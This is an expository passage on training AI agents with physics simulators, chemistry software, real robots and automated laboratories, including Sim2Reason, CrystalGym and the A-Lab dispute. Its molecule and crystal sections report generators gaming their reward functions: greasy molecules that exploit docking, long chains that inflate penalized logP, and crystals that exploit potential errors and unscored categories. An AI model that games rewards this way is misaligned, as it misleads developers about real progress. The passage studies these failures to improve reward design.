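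The potential is a learned surrogate, a fast model trained on the output of a slow one. Calculating 3,000 training structures with DFT would take the cluster half an hour. Each density reward would then take 83 minutes on one machine instead of 1.9 years. That saves a lot of time for an agent that studies one material at many temperatures, but an agent that explores 10,000 materials would need 208 days of DFT calculations if each material required its own potential. A general-purpose potential avoids most of those calculations, but it is least reliable for the unusual materials such an agent may seek out.

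### Practising cheaply first

Developers can save computing by using the compute-intensive simulator only late in training. A robot reaching for a tomato moves in much the same way whether the tomato is soft or rigid. *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation* therefore starts training with a rigid object of the same shape and switches to the soft one once the policy has stopped improving.

*WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for handling industrial wires, models a wire as a chain of rigid links for large-scale training and keeps a deformable model mainly for evaluation. The chain model ran in 8,192 copies at once, but the deformable one failed at 4,096 because PhysX identifies each soft body with a 12-bit number. A larger graphics card wouldn't remove that limit. Using the deformable model mainly for tests makes sense because a test may need only a few thousand episodes, while training needs millions.

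*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) makes the choice of simulator part of the training problem. The program can choose among several simulators that differ in fidelity and in the computing they need, and the total computing used must stay within a fixed budget.

Practice in a simplified simulator, which takes less compute, helps only with skills that don't depend on the physics it leaves out. A policy that has learned to grip a rigid tomato hard has to unlearn this when the tomato is modeled as soft. If the simplified simulator makes a good technique impossible, the policy may never discover it.

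### Using a cheap simulator to reduce noise

Another approach uses both simulators in every update without training the policy to do well in the cheap one. The program runs the policy in the costly simulator, then runs it in the cheap one from the same starting state and with the same random choices. It also makes many more cheap runs to find their average. The corrected result is

$$X_{\text{high}}+c\,(X_{\text{low}}-\mu_{\text{low}}),$$

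where X_high and X_low are the results of the paired runs, μ_low is the cheap simulator's average and c is a constant fitted to the data. Suppose the humanoid happens to start on a difficult patch of ground. If the cheap run scores 20 points below the cheap average, the poor score in the costly simulator is probably also due partly to the ground, and the formula adds most of those points back. The correction averages to zero, so a constant bias in the cheap simulator cancels out.

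With the best value of c, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. At ρ = 0.9 it falls to 19%, and one costly run is worth about five. At ρ = 0.3 it falls only to 91%. The best number of cheap runs per costly run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w_{\text{high}}}{w_{\text{low}}}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}},$$

where w is the cost of a run, as long as this is at least one. If a costly run takes 100 times as much computing, that means about 21 cheap runs at ρ = 0.9 but only three at ρ = 0.3. However little the cheap simulator costs, it can't make each costly run worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²). A hundredfold gain would need a correlation of 0.995.

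*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) developed this method for a simpler learning algorithm. In one test, the method still worked when the low-fidelity simulator's reward was the exact opposite of the real one, because the coefficient c can change sign, which makes a strong negative correlation as informative as an equally strong positive one.

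The later paper by Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues adapts the method to PPO. Its low-fidelity simulator used coarser time steps and simpler collision shapes, and ignored collisions between parts of the robot's own body. At the smallest budgets on rough ground, the humanoid trained with this method did as well as one trained on 16 times as much high-fidelity data. Ordinary training was failing at those budgets, so the factor of 16 doesn't mean that each high-fidelity run became 16 times as informative. The comparison also leaves out the computing needed to generate the low-fidelity data.

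Across 16 combinations of robot, terrain and computing budget, the method beat training on high-compute simulation data alone in 14 and made no clear difference in the other two. Simply mixing high-compute and low-compute data worked very well for a four-legged robot whose low-compute training transferred easily, but the humanoid's performance showed no clear gain or got worse.

On a real arm that had to pick up a cube, the same method raised success from 40% to 92% after 320 real attempts per training run. Training on the real attempts alone reached 55%. Each approach was run only three times, but the worst run with the correction beat the best run without it.

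The correction can add noise when the program estimates c from too little data. In simpler versions of the method, it increased the noise in most updates, sometimes more than a thousandfold. The full version checks each correction and drops those that don't help. It also restarts the paired low-fidelity runs from recorded states at short intervals to keep them similar to the high-fidelity runs, but these restarts can introduce a small bias.

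### Multilevel methods

Multilevel Monte Carlo extends the idea to a series of increasingly fine grids. It estimates the average on the coarsest grid from a large number of runs, then adds corrections,

$$\mathbb{E}[P_L]=\mathbb{E}[P_0]+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}[P_\ell-P_{\ell-1}],$$

where P_ℓ is the result on grid ℓ, and each correction compares two neighbouring grids under the same random conditions. If the two grids give similar results, a few runs are enough to estimate the difference.

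The saving depends on whether these differences shrink faster than the computing per run grows. If they do, halving the error takes only four times the computing. Otherwise, the finest grids use most of the computing, as *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (2013) explains. In the earlier example with p = 4 and q = 1, if the differences shrink in proportion to the grid spacing, halving the error takes about 16 times the computing instead of 64. *A multilevel Monte Carlo method for asymptotic-preserving particle schemes* (2019) notes that in such a case the finest grid needs only a fixed number of runs. The total can't fall further, because even one run on a grid twice as fine takes 16 times the computing.

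Contact between objects can make the method less useful. If a cube stays on the table on one grid and falls off on the next, the difference between the grids' results varies about as much as the results themselves, so the extra levels save little computing. The method also estimates the score of one fixed policy, so it needs new runs whenever training changes the policy.

### Adding detail only where it matters

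A simulator doesn't have to model everything in a scene in equal detail. The engine described in *Alloy* (2026) uses separate solvers for rigid bodies, cloth, sand and liquids, and links them within each control step. In a kitchen with one towel, only the towel needs the cloth solver. The most demanding object can still take up most of the computing time. *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method* (2026) found that thread needed little computing, so the soft tissue became the main bottleneck when many copies ran together.

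Developers could also use the soft-body model only when the robot touches something. If soft-body steps take 230 times as much computing time as rigid ones and contact takes up a tenth of each episode, the average step takes 24 times as long as a rigid one instead of 230. The speedup can't exceed a factor of ten, because steps with contact still take the full time. The speedup may be smaller on a graphics card, where copies of the simulation that advance together have to wait for the slowest. The program also needs a rule for when to switch, and a policy can exploit a bad rule by staying in states where the simulator uses its crude model.

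### Whether cheaper computing removes the limit

It is reasonable to expect some of these computing demands to shrink. *Physical AI* reports that Isaac Gym ran two to three orders of magnitude faster than older systems because it kept physics and training on the same graphics card. Cheaper hardware would have taken many years to deliver the gain that came from this one software change. Walking policies now train in minutes, so computing has largely stopped being the limit for some rigid-body tasks.

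If the price of a calculation halves every two years, cheaper hardware alone would take about 16 years to close the 230-fold gap between the soft-body and rigid tasks. In the example with p = 4 and q = 1, halving the error at the same price would take 12 years, and reducing it tenfold would take 40. Developers can move faster by spending more or by finding better algorithms. Past software improvements have included gains well above a factor of 230, so training on soft objects could plausibly become affordable much sooner than hardware prices alone suggest.

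Cheaper computing helps molecular simulation less. Lower prices let a laboratory buy more machines, but they don't shorten a single run, because each step depends on the one before. Shortening a run requires faster steps, so learned potentials matter more here than cheaper processors. Larger systems also use up added computing quickly. If a method's computation grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, doubling the computing budget allows only about 10% more electrons.

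## Language models trained on the output of simulators

A single language model can answer questions about pulleys, proteins and crystals, so training one on simulator output tests whether simulators can train general agents more directly than training a walking policy does. The computation is also divided differently between model and simulator. A model may write thousands of words before it commits to an answer, and a short run of a physics engine is enough to grade it, so for mechanics the simulator needs less computation than the model. For molecules, the simulator can still need far more.

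### Exam questions from a physics engine

The internet has plenty of mathematics problems with answers but far fewer physics problems with answers. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) use the MuJoCo simulator to generate more of them in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*. The coauthors include Deepak Pathak, whose optimism about simulation for robots was discussed earlier.

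Sim2Reason assembles random scenes from ready-made parts, such as a block on a slope or a mass hanging from a pulley. Rules determine which parts can connect. MuJoCo runs each scene and records speeds, forces and string tensions. The program then picks an object, a quantity and a moment, uses templates to describe the scene in words, and generates a question, such as how fast block A is moving after three seconds. The answer is the value MuJoCo recorded.

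The language model writes several solutions to each question. A solution earns a reward if its final answer is within 5% of the recorded value, and nothing otherwise. Training compares the solutions with one another,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where r is the reward, and makes the model more likely to write solutions with a positive A. If two of eight solutions are right, each of those gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the program draws another question. Most of the models trained for 200 updates of 32 questions, or about 6,400 questions in all.

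A model can answer some questions correctly with bad reasoning. Suppose a one-kilogram block rests on a four-kilogram block, and a string pulls the lower one with 10 newtons on a smooth floor. If friction holds the blocks together, they accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. A model that treats them as one five-kilogram block gets this right without checking whether the upper block slips. Sim2Reason looks for such shortcuts by removing one part of the scene, or gluing two parts together, and running MuJoCo again. If the answer stays the same, it discards the question. This filter removes about 15% of questions. The smallest model's score on Physics Olympiad problems rose from 5.7% to 13.2% with the filter, but only to 7.1% without it.

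The Olympiad test consists of 77 mechanics problems set between 1967 and 2025. None of the training questions came from an exam.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-30B had only 100 updates because its answers are long. The gains of 4 to 8 points equal three to six problems, so chance could explain part of any single gain. Chance is less likely to explain why all five models improved, although they all took the same test. Qwen2.5-32B also rose from 34.4% to 52.3% on mechanics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and by three or four points on two other physics benchmarks.

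Prabhudesai and colleagues also collected 200,000 solutions to the same questions from stronger models and trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate them. This lowered its Olympiad score from 19.8% to 15.9%, perhaps because imitation changed the model too much and overwrote existing skills.

### What the models learned

Much of the improvement wasn't specific to physics. Training the 3B model on ordinary mathematics problems instead raised its Olympiad score to 10.0%, a gain more than half as large as the one from simulated mechanics. Two other groups had trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, and their models scored 24.7% and 25.5%, about the same as the 25.2% from Sim2Reason. The simulator-trained model also improved by 4.4 points on a mathematics benchmark with no mechanics in it. More careful arithmetic and longer reasoning would help on all of these tests, and Qwen3-30B's answers did get longer as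 its accuracy rose.

The simulator is still useful as a source of questions. A version of Qwen3-30B trained on more than 5,000 physics problems that people had collected scored 38.6%, solving about one problem fewer than the Sim2Reason version. Some of the learning also carried over to situations outside the program's library of scenes. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B failed all eight attempts at a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star, and afterward it succeeded in four of eight.

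Prabhudesai and colleagues call this "sim-to-real transfer", but they test on exam problems rather than physical systems. Olympiad pulley problems typically assume a massless string and a frictionless axle. The official answer follows from Newton's laws under those assumptions, and MuJoCo solves the same equations under the same assumptions. The reality gap between simulator and exam is close to zero because nobody has to measure a real pulley.

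Sim2Reason also leaves out much of what makes physical work difficult. Its program cuts a recording at the point where an acceleration suddenly jumps because a block has hit a pulley or fallen off a ledge. A robot clearing a table has to deal with events like these. The program does keep textbook collisions, in which the question states how much the objects bounce.

The 5% margin allows for numerical error in MuJoCo, but it can also hide mistakes. A pendulum that swings 45 degrees to each side takes 4% longer per swing than the usual small-angle formula predicts. A model that applied the formula where it doesn't hold would still earn the full reward.

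For textbook mechanics, MuJoCo is good enough for deployment in the sense used earlier, since models trained on its output alone do better on the actual exams. The experiment did not test whether the same models would be better at packing a box, because they never had to choose a movement and deal with its consequences.

### Molecules scored by software

Language models can also generate molecules, since chemists have notations for writing them as text. In *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation*, Ouyang, Lan and Lin (2026) first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate more than 200,000 known molecules. They then rewarded it for properties computed by RDKit, a standard chemistry program, using the same within-group comparison as Sim2Reason.

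One of these properties is logP, which describes whether a compound prefers oil or water. A chemist measures it by shaking the compound with octanol and water and comparing the concentrations in the two layers. RDKit estimates it by adding up a contribution for each atom. The task was to write molecules with a logP between −2.5 and −2.0. Before reinforcement learning, 0.46% of the model's molecules met this target, and afterwards 47% did. (An older method reached 85.5%, though its molecules were much more alike.)

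Ouyang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because anyone who runs RDKit on the same molecule gets the same number, but that number may be inaccurate. The logP estimation method, which Wildman and Crippen published in 1999, had a typical error of about 0.68 even on the molecules they had fitted it to. With an error that large, a molecule that RDKit places in the middle of the target range has only about a 29% chance of having a measured logP in that range.

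Another reward, QED, combines several computed properties into a score for how much a molecule resembles existing drugs. QED is defined by the calculation, so RDKit's value can't be wrong, but it is uncertain whether a molecule with a higher score makes a better drug.

A third reward, penalized logP, subtracts points from logP for large rings and for molecules that look hard to make. The best molecule in the training data scores 4.5, and the trained model reached 31. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that long carbon chains are a trivial way to raise this score. They limited the length of the molecules and used the logarithm of the score as the reward, so each additional point increased the reward by less. But the logarithm doesn't change how the molecules rank, so the most fat-soluble chain still gets the highest reward.

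### Useless molecules with good docking scores

Drug researchers more often use docking programs, which try a molecule in different positions in a protein's pocket and estimate how tightly it would bind. In *Hit and Lead Discovery with Explorative RL and Fragment-based Molecule Generation*, Yang (2021) describes docking as a potentially ideal reward because it is a simple proxy for therapeutic potential. Yang also notes that generators often produce unrealistic molecules, and builds new ones from known fragments to prevent this.

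Without such restrictions, a generator learns to exploit weaknesses in the docking formula. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) deliberately demonstrates this by rewarding a generator only for docking score against the protein ClpP. The best-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy, and the paper dismisses them as not meaningful because such compounds tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly. *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers* (2023) reports the same problem, which arose unintentionally, and addresses it by adding terms for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis to the reward.

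Docking scores can mislead even when no model is trained on them. In *Rethinking Specificity in SBDD* (2024), about 30% of molecules drawn at random from a library scored better than the reference molecules for the same proteins. At that rate, the best of ten random molecules would beat the reference 97% of the time, so beating it is very weak evidence that a generator works.

Unlike some studies, *PMO-Dock* (2026), a benchmark, found no implausible structures when it inspected the output of several generators by eye. It also found that docking the same molecule twice can give different scores, and that three ordinary runs gave more stable results than one run with twice the search effort. The cruder exploits may therefore be avoidable, but a molecule can look sensible and still fail to bind, which only a measurement would reveal. *BoKDiff* (2025) ranks molecules by scores for docking, drug-likeness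 and ease of synthesis because it considers laboratory tests of new molecules infeasible.

### Quantum calculations as the reward

DFT is a better approximation than a docking formula, and *CrystalGym* (Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses it directly to compute the reward. An agent chooses an element for each empty position in a crystal. DFT then calculates a property of the resulting crystal, and the reward depends on how close that property is to a target.

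One of their agents, the language model Llama-3 8B, got close to the target density within a few hundred episodes when trained on a single crystal. With five crystals to fill, it had learned nothing useful after 10,000 episodes, although two standard algorithms with much smaller networks succeeded at the same task. The training method may be the cause, since it updated the model after every episode, which makes learning very noisy.

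Band gaps were harder for every agent. The reward is

$$r=e^{-(p-\hat p)^2},$$

where p is the calculated gap and p̂ the target, both in electronvolts, and a calculation that fails earns −1. With a target of 1.12, silicon's measured gap, a metal with no gap at all earns 0.29. An agent that keeps hitting failed calculations can therefore improve a lot by proposing metals, and one of the standard algorithms settled there. The target has a problem of its own. Ordinary DFT gives silicon a gap of about 0.6, so silicon would earn 0.76, while a crystal whose real gap is too large could earn a perfect score.

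An agent can practice far more with a machine-learning interatomic potential than with DFT, but the potential has more errors for the agent to exploit. Govindarajan and colleagues cite crystal generators, including language models, for which 50% of the output was stable according to an early potential but only 11% according to DFT.

*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail what happens when a generator trains on such a potential. The generator learns by the same comparison within groups, though it isn't a language model. The reward depends on how a crystal's energy compares with the lowest energy that known compounds of the same elements can reach. A crystal far above that level would tend to break down into those compounds.

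At first, the reward had no upper limit and grew as a crystal's energy fell further below the level. The generator shifted to compounds of lithium and oxygen whose energies the potential badly underestimated. When the researchers capped the reward, the generator shifted to combinations of elements with few known compounds, where the level was easier to beat. The researchers then stopped scoring those combinations, which also meant that unscored crystals were never penalised. The share of unscored crystals rose from 19% to 58%, mostly through single elements in new packings. A public benchmark counted these single-element crystals as new materials, and they made up 53.5% of the generator's apparent discoveries. A penalty for single elements cut that share to 0.4%.

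With all these repairs in place, the share of crystals that the benchmark rates as new, distinct and nearly stable rose from 13.4% to 45.5%. The researchers checked some of these crystals with DFT, and the results matched the potential's for 63 of the 67 that had enough known competing compounds. For another 21, too few competing compounds were known for the check to be conclusive. "Nearly stable" means within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the known compounds. The generator learned to produce more crystals within that margin, but the number of new crystals that passed the stricter test for full stability was 8 out of 2,500 before training and 7 after.

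Both projects were entirely computational. *Materials Informatics* (2026) describes a project by Xian and colleagues that included experiments on nickel–titanium alloys. Their agent builds a recipe one element at a time, and a model fitted to earlier measurements predicts the reward. The researchers then test the agent's promising recipes experimentally and use the results to refit the model. This agent is also specialised, not a language model.

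### Revising instructions instead of weights

Some simulations take too long to supply thousands of rewards. *MDForge* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write complete molecular dynamics programs to predict how strongly small "guest" molecules bind inside a ring-shaped "host". The reward is the negative of a program's average error against measured binding energies. Testing a program on one guest takes about two GPU-hours, and each host comes with four training guests, so one reward takes about eight GPU-hours. At that rate, even one attempt at each of Sim2Reason's 6,400 questions would take a single GPU almost six years.

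MDForge therefore leaves the model's weights θ alone and changes the text it reads. After trial t, it computes

$$C_{t+1}=\text{Update}(C_t,\pi_t,o_t,r_t),\qquad \pi_{t+1}\sim\text{LLM}_\theta(\cdot\mid C_{t+1}),$$

where C is the text, π the program, o the simulator's reports and r the reward. The reports come from every stage of the simulation, so a failed trial yields more than one number. Three copies of the model, acting as specialists in force fields, sampling and analysis, discuss the reports and recommend a change. In one case the analysis showed that neighbouring parts of a simulation overlapped too little for a reliable result, and the model added a one-line check.

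The programs for a host called CB[7] improved clearly over five trials. On ten guests that the model hadn't trained on, the first program ordered about 27 of the 45 possible pairs correctly by binding strength and the fifth about 35, compared with about 38 for a standard program designed by human experts. For another host, OAH, the chosen program ranked all four training guests correctly but got only six of ten new pairs right, barely better than guessing, which suggests that four examples can be too few to learn from.

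Wang and colleagues then ranked ten new candidates for CB[7] and tested the top one, the drug bromantane, in the laboratory. It bound about four times as tightly as a reference compound known for very strong binding. This is evidence that the program can find a good binder, but only one candidate was measured, and the other nine might have bound just as tightly. Bromantane also contains a cage of carbon atoms called adamantane, and chemists already knew that CB[7] binds some adamantane compounds very tightly.

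Unlike in Sim2Reason, the agent here is trying to improve the simulator itself, and the simulator's predictions are graded against laboratory measurements. The agent can't raise its reward by exploiting the force field unless doing so also brings the predictions closer to experiment.

*El Agente Forjador* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also stores what an agent learns outside its weights, as tested software tools for quantum chemistry and quantum dynamics. Weaker models that reused tools written by a stronger one completed up to 16.5 percentage points more tasks. An automatic evaluator checks that the code runs and that the simulation and results are complete. These checks catch many mistakes but don't compare the answer with a measurement.

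### Why a proof checker is harder to fool

Automatic rewards have been most successful in mathematics and programming. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) attributes the clearest successes to checkers that don't depend on the model's own judgment. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a model can earn reward only by producing valid proofs, however hard it searches. Errors can still arise in translating the intended problem into a formal statement.

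Other checkers for mathematics and code are less strict. A program can pass 20 tests and fail the 21st, and a checker that compares final answers may reject a correct one in an unfamiliar form. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe such a checker by the rate ρ₀ at which it accepts wrong answers and the rate ρ₁ at which it rejects right ones. A solution with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of

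$$\rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,p .$$

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. Training is slower than with a perfect checker, but it still moves the model toward right answers.

This result depends on the error rates being the same for every kind of answer, and a simulator's rates aren't. Suppose a generator proposes a million molecules. A hundred of them bind and a thousand greasy ones don't, but the docking program scores all 1,100 highly. It has accepted only 0.1% of the wrong answers, but 91% of the rewards go to greasy molecules. Training makes those more common, so the error rate rises with every update. Docking each molecule again doesn't help, because the program makes the same mistake each time.

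| Checker | What a top score establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The formal statement is proved | The statement may not match the intended problem |
| Program tests | The program passes those tests | Other inputs may fail |
| MuJoCo, for textbook mechanics | The answer is within 5% of the simulated value | A wrong method can land inside the margin |
| Docking program | The molecule suits the scoring formula | Greasy molecules suit it too |
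| Interatomic potential | The predicted energy is close to that of known compounds | The potential may be wrong, or better compounds unknown |
| Laboratory measurement | The sample has the property under those conditions | Noise, impurities and instrument errors |

In Sim2Reason, MuJoCo is nearly an exact checker because the correct exam answers come from the same idealized calculation that it performs. For a drug or a crystal, the right answer depends on how the real substance behaves, and a simulator's result is not guaranteed to match that.

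## Training on real robots and in automated laboratories

A developer who doesn't trust a simulator's scores can let an agent practise in the real world and use measurements as the reward. Levine and other sceptics of simulation expect robots to gain most of their knowledge from real data. Like simulation, real-world training has to supply enough practice of good enough quality. Robots that handle objects have come much closer to this in the past year than laboratories that make new materials.

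### Robots that improve with practice

Most robot learning still relies mainly on human demonstrations, as Levine notes in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*. A policy that only imitates people is rarely faster or more reliable than they are, so researchers have begun to add reinforcement learning on real machines.

Physical Intelligence, Levine's company, has published two ways of doing this. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, leave a large pretrained policy unchanged and train a small network to adjust its movements. The large policy proposes a short sequence of actions, ã, and the small network learns to choose a sequence a that minimizes

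$$-Q(s,a)+\beta\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2 ,$$

where Q is a learned estimate of future reward and β sets the penalty for departing from the proposal. This penalty keeps the robot from wasting its limited practice on movements that are obviously useless. Removing it did more harm than removing any other part of the method.

The robots practised driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of data. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robots performed the hardest part of some tasks up to three times faster. Half of the trained policy's Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, using the slight give in the parts. No person had shown it how to do this, and it probably couldn't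 have learned to in a simulator with perfectly rigid parts.

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train the whole policy instead. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action brings success closer than the network predicted, the program labels it as good. The policy trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and developers then prompt it to produce good ones.

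Two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections, raised the number of T-shirts and shorts that the robots folded per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round before doubling after the second. Each attempt was limited to ten minutes, so the attempts in a round took at most 160 robot-hours.

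QT-Opt, an earlier grasping project, needed more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). The newer policies need far fewer attempts because they already have some skill when practice begins. Amin and colleagues' policy had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so the practice figures exclude most of the real data used to train it.

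### Ninety-six robots for one day

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 96 two-armed robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box. They made 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours of operation. Human demonstrations and corrections had already brought the policy to 79.2% success, and practice raised this to 98.3%. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded 75% of the time.

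The policy copied actions only from successful attempts. The program used failures to choose which successes to train the policy on more often. It took up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before a failure and searched the successful attempts for similar moments. In a test with 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it. With only eight robots, practice made the policy worse, perhaps because the robots' successes didn't cover enough of the situations in which it failed.

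A success rate of 98.3% still means a failure about every three hours of continuous packing. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, developers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The fleet could complete 3,000 attempts in roughly two hours, while one robot would need more than eight days, so a fleet is useful for testing as well as training.

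The researchers trained a separate policy for each task. If each of 1,000 household tasks took a day of the fleet's time, training would take almost three years. However, practice on one task may help with others. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), 16 robots trained a single policy on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. They collected about 60 hours of experience in four hours, which raised the average score on the four longest tasks from 0.79 to 0.91. A policy trained only by imitation scored 0.68. The score gives half credit for steps the robot completes imperfectly or on a second try, so it isn't a success rate.

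### Resets, faults and supervision

Practice on real robots takes much longer than the hours of data it produces. In Xu and colleagues' Ethernet experiment, five minutes of useful data took about 40 minutes to collect. In the fleet of 96 robots, an average of only 65 were working at any moment outside the lunch break. People had to judge every attempt and reset the scene after it, at a rate of 24 attempts a minute.

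A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes. Of the 30 robot breakdowns, 19 began with a computer or network problem and nine with a problem in hardware such as a joint, battery or sensor. The breakdowns took up only 1.3% of the robots' time because the rest of the fleet kept working. The researchers calculated that if every fault had stopped all the robots for ten minutes, the fleet would have completed about a quarter fewer attempts.

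For some skills, the damage from failures is a bigger obstacle than the amount of practice. Choi and colleagues' simulated humanoid practised for the equivalent of 85 days, which 96 real robots could match in about 21 hours. But a humanoid learning from scratch falls constantly, and real falls break hardware. Robot arms also need protection. In *BEE* (2026), which allows at most 90 attempts per task, an operator takes over whenever the robot is about to fail in a way it can't recover from. Levine told Patel that robots can often correct their mistakes with laundry or dishes and learn from them, but that driving mistakes are too serious for this. Real practice can therefore refine many household skills, but simulation is still safer for learning to walk or learning from car crashes.

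### The closed loop in a laboratory

In an automated laboratory, a program proposes a recipe, which might specify the powders to mix and how long to heat them. Robots prepare the sample, and instruments measure it. The program then updates its estimates of which recipes work and proposes another.

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, the main measurement is X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so a program can use the pattern to identify the product. The laboratory runs at night, but not entirely by itself. When a rack jams or a sample spills, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

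Periodic Labs wants to train language-model agents in such a loop. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind. "Nature is our RL environment," Fedus says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. The company's agents would use quantum-mechanical simulations, but their reward would come from experiments, which would also expose errors in the simulations.

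The founders argue that existing data can't replace a laboratory because published measurements are noisy and few papers report failures. Fedus mentions a property whose reported values span many orders of magnitude. They also argue that an agent needs to act on its ideas and try again, as human scientists do. Cubuk adds that a measured property such as strength is "hard to hack". He told Physics Today, in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), that "theory and simulations are not enough" for solid-state physics. In that interview he described new superconductors as a goal and reported no results.

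The argument about data is sound, because more computing can't recover unpublished results from failed experiments. But the founders' goal makes training difficult. They want to find a material that superconducts above 135 kelvin, roughly the record at ordinary pressure. Success would be easy to recognise, but almost every sample will fail, and an agent learns nothing from comparing attempts that all score zero. The agent will need intermediate rewards, such as whether a recipe produced the intended compound. Outside researchers have questioned this kind of result from the A-Lab.

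### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. It had tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% produced their target. The targets came from DFT calculations, and the lab's software identified each product by comparing its X-ray diffraction pattern with patterns computed from known and predicted structures.

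Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that none of the materials was new. Their main objection concerned whether the atoms were ordered. In a calculated crystal with two metals, each metal usually has its own positions, but in a real sample from a hot furnace the metals may share those positions at random, and chemists may already know the disordered compound. The two versions can have the same strong diffraction peaks and differ only in weak ones, so an automatic comparison can misidentify one as the other.

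Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Scientific American reports that the paper was later corrected. The robots did mix and heat the powders, so the dispute doesn't undermine that achievement. The interpretation of the measurements was weaker. It relied on calculated structures with neatly ordered atoms, so a simplification in the simulator affected which experiments counted as successes.

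### How real rewards can mislead

A fairly accurate test can still produce many false successes when real ones are rare. If a fraction b of recipes works, and the test accepts a fraction t of the good samples and f of the bad ones, the share of reported successes that are real is

$$\frac{tb}{tb+f(1-b)} .$$

Suppose 10% of recipes work, and the test accepts 90% of good samples and 10% of bad ones. Then half the reported successes are false. Training on these reports would reward bad samples that pass the test, much as docking scores rewarded greasy molecules. Cubuk is right that the test is harder to fool when the reward is the force needed to break a sample, because that measurement needs much less interpretation.

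Researchers can misinterpret even an accurate measurement. In 2023 a Korean team announced that a lead-based material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, partly because its electrical resistance dropped sharply near 104 °C. Other laboratories traced the drop to copper sulfide, an impurity whose structure changes at about that temperature. An agent rewarded for sudden drops in resistance could have learned to make copper sulfide instead of a superconductor.

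Robot practice has a similar problem, and it gets worse as the policy improves. If the people who judge the phone packing mislabel 1% of attempts, then at 79.2% success, about 4% of the attempts they call failures are really successes. At 98.3% success, the share is 37%, so the program would spend much of its effort correcting mistakes the robot hadn't made.

### Experiments per day

The table compares how long different systems would take to run 10,000 trials and 1 million trials. For reinforcement learning, 10,000 is a modest number. The rate for Recursion, a drug company that photographs cells after different treatments, is based on a Scientific American report that it runs up to 2.2 million experiments a week.

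| System | Trials per day | Time for 10,000 | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 2023 | 21 | 1.3 years | 130 years |
| 96 robots packing phones | 9,834 | 1 day | 3.4 months |
| Recursion | Up to 314,000 | 46 minutes | 3 days |

Govindarajan and colleagues' language model learned nothing useful from 10,000 attempts, which would have taken 1.3 years at the A-Lab's 2023 rate. The A-Lab is now faster, working at about 100 times the pace of a human researcher according to Scientific American, but training by blind trial and error would still be a poor use of it.

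The times for Recursion also apply only if the agent doesn't have to wait for results before choosing its next experiments. If treated cells take three days to respond, 100 rounds of learning take 300 days, however many samples each round contains. An agent in a fast laboratory therefore needs to learn a lot from a few large batches.

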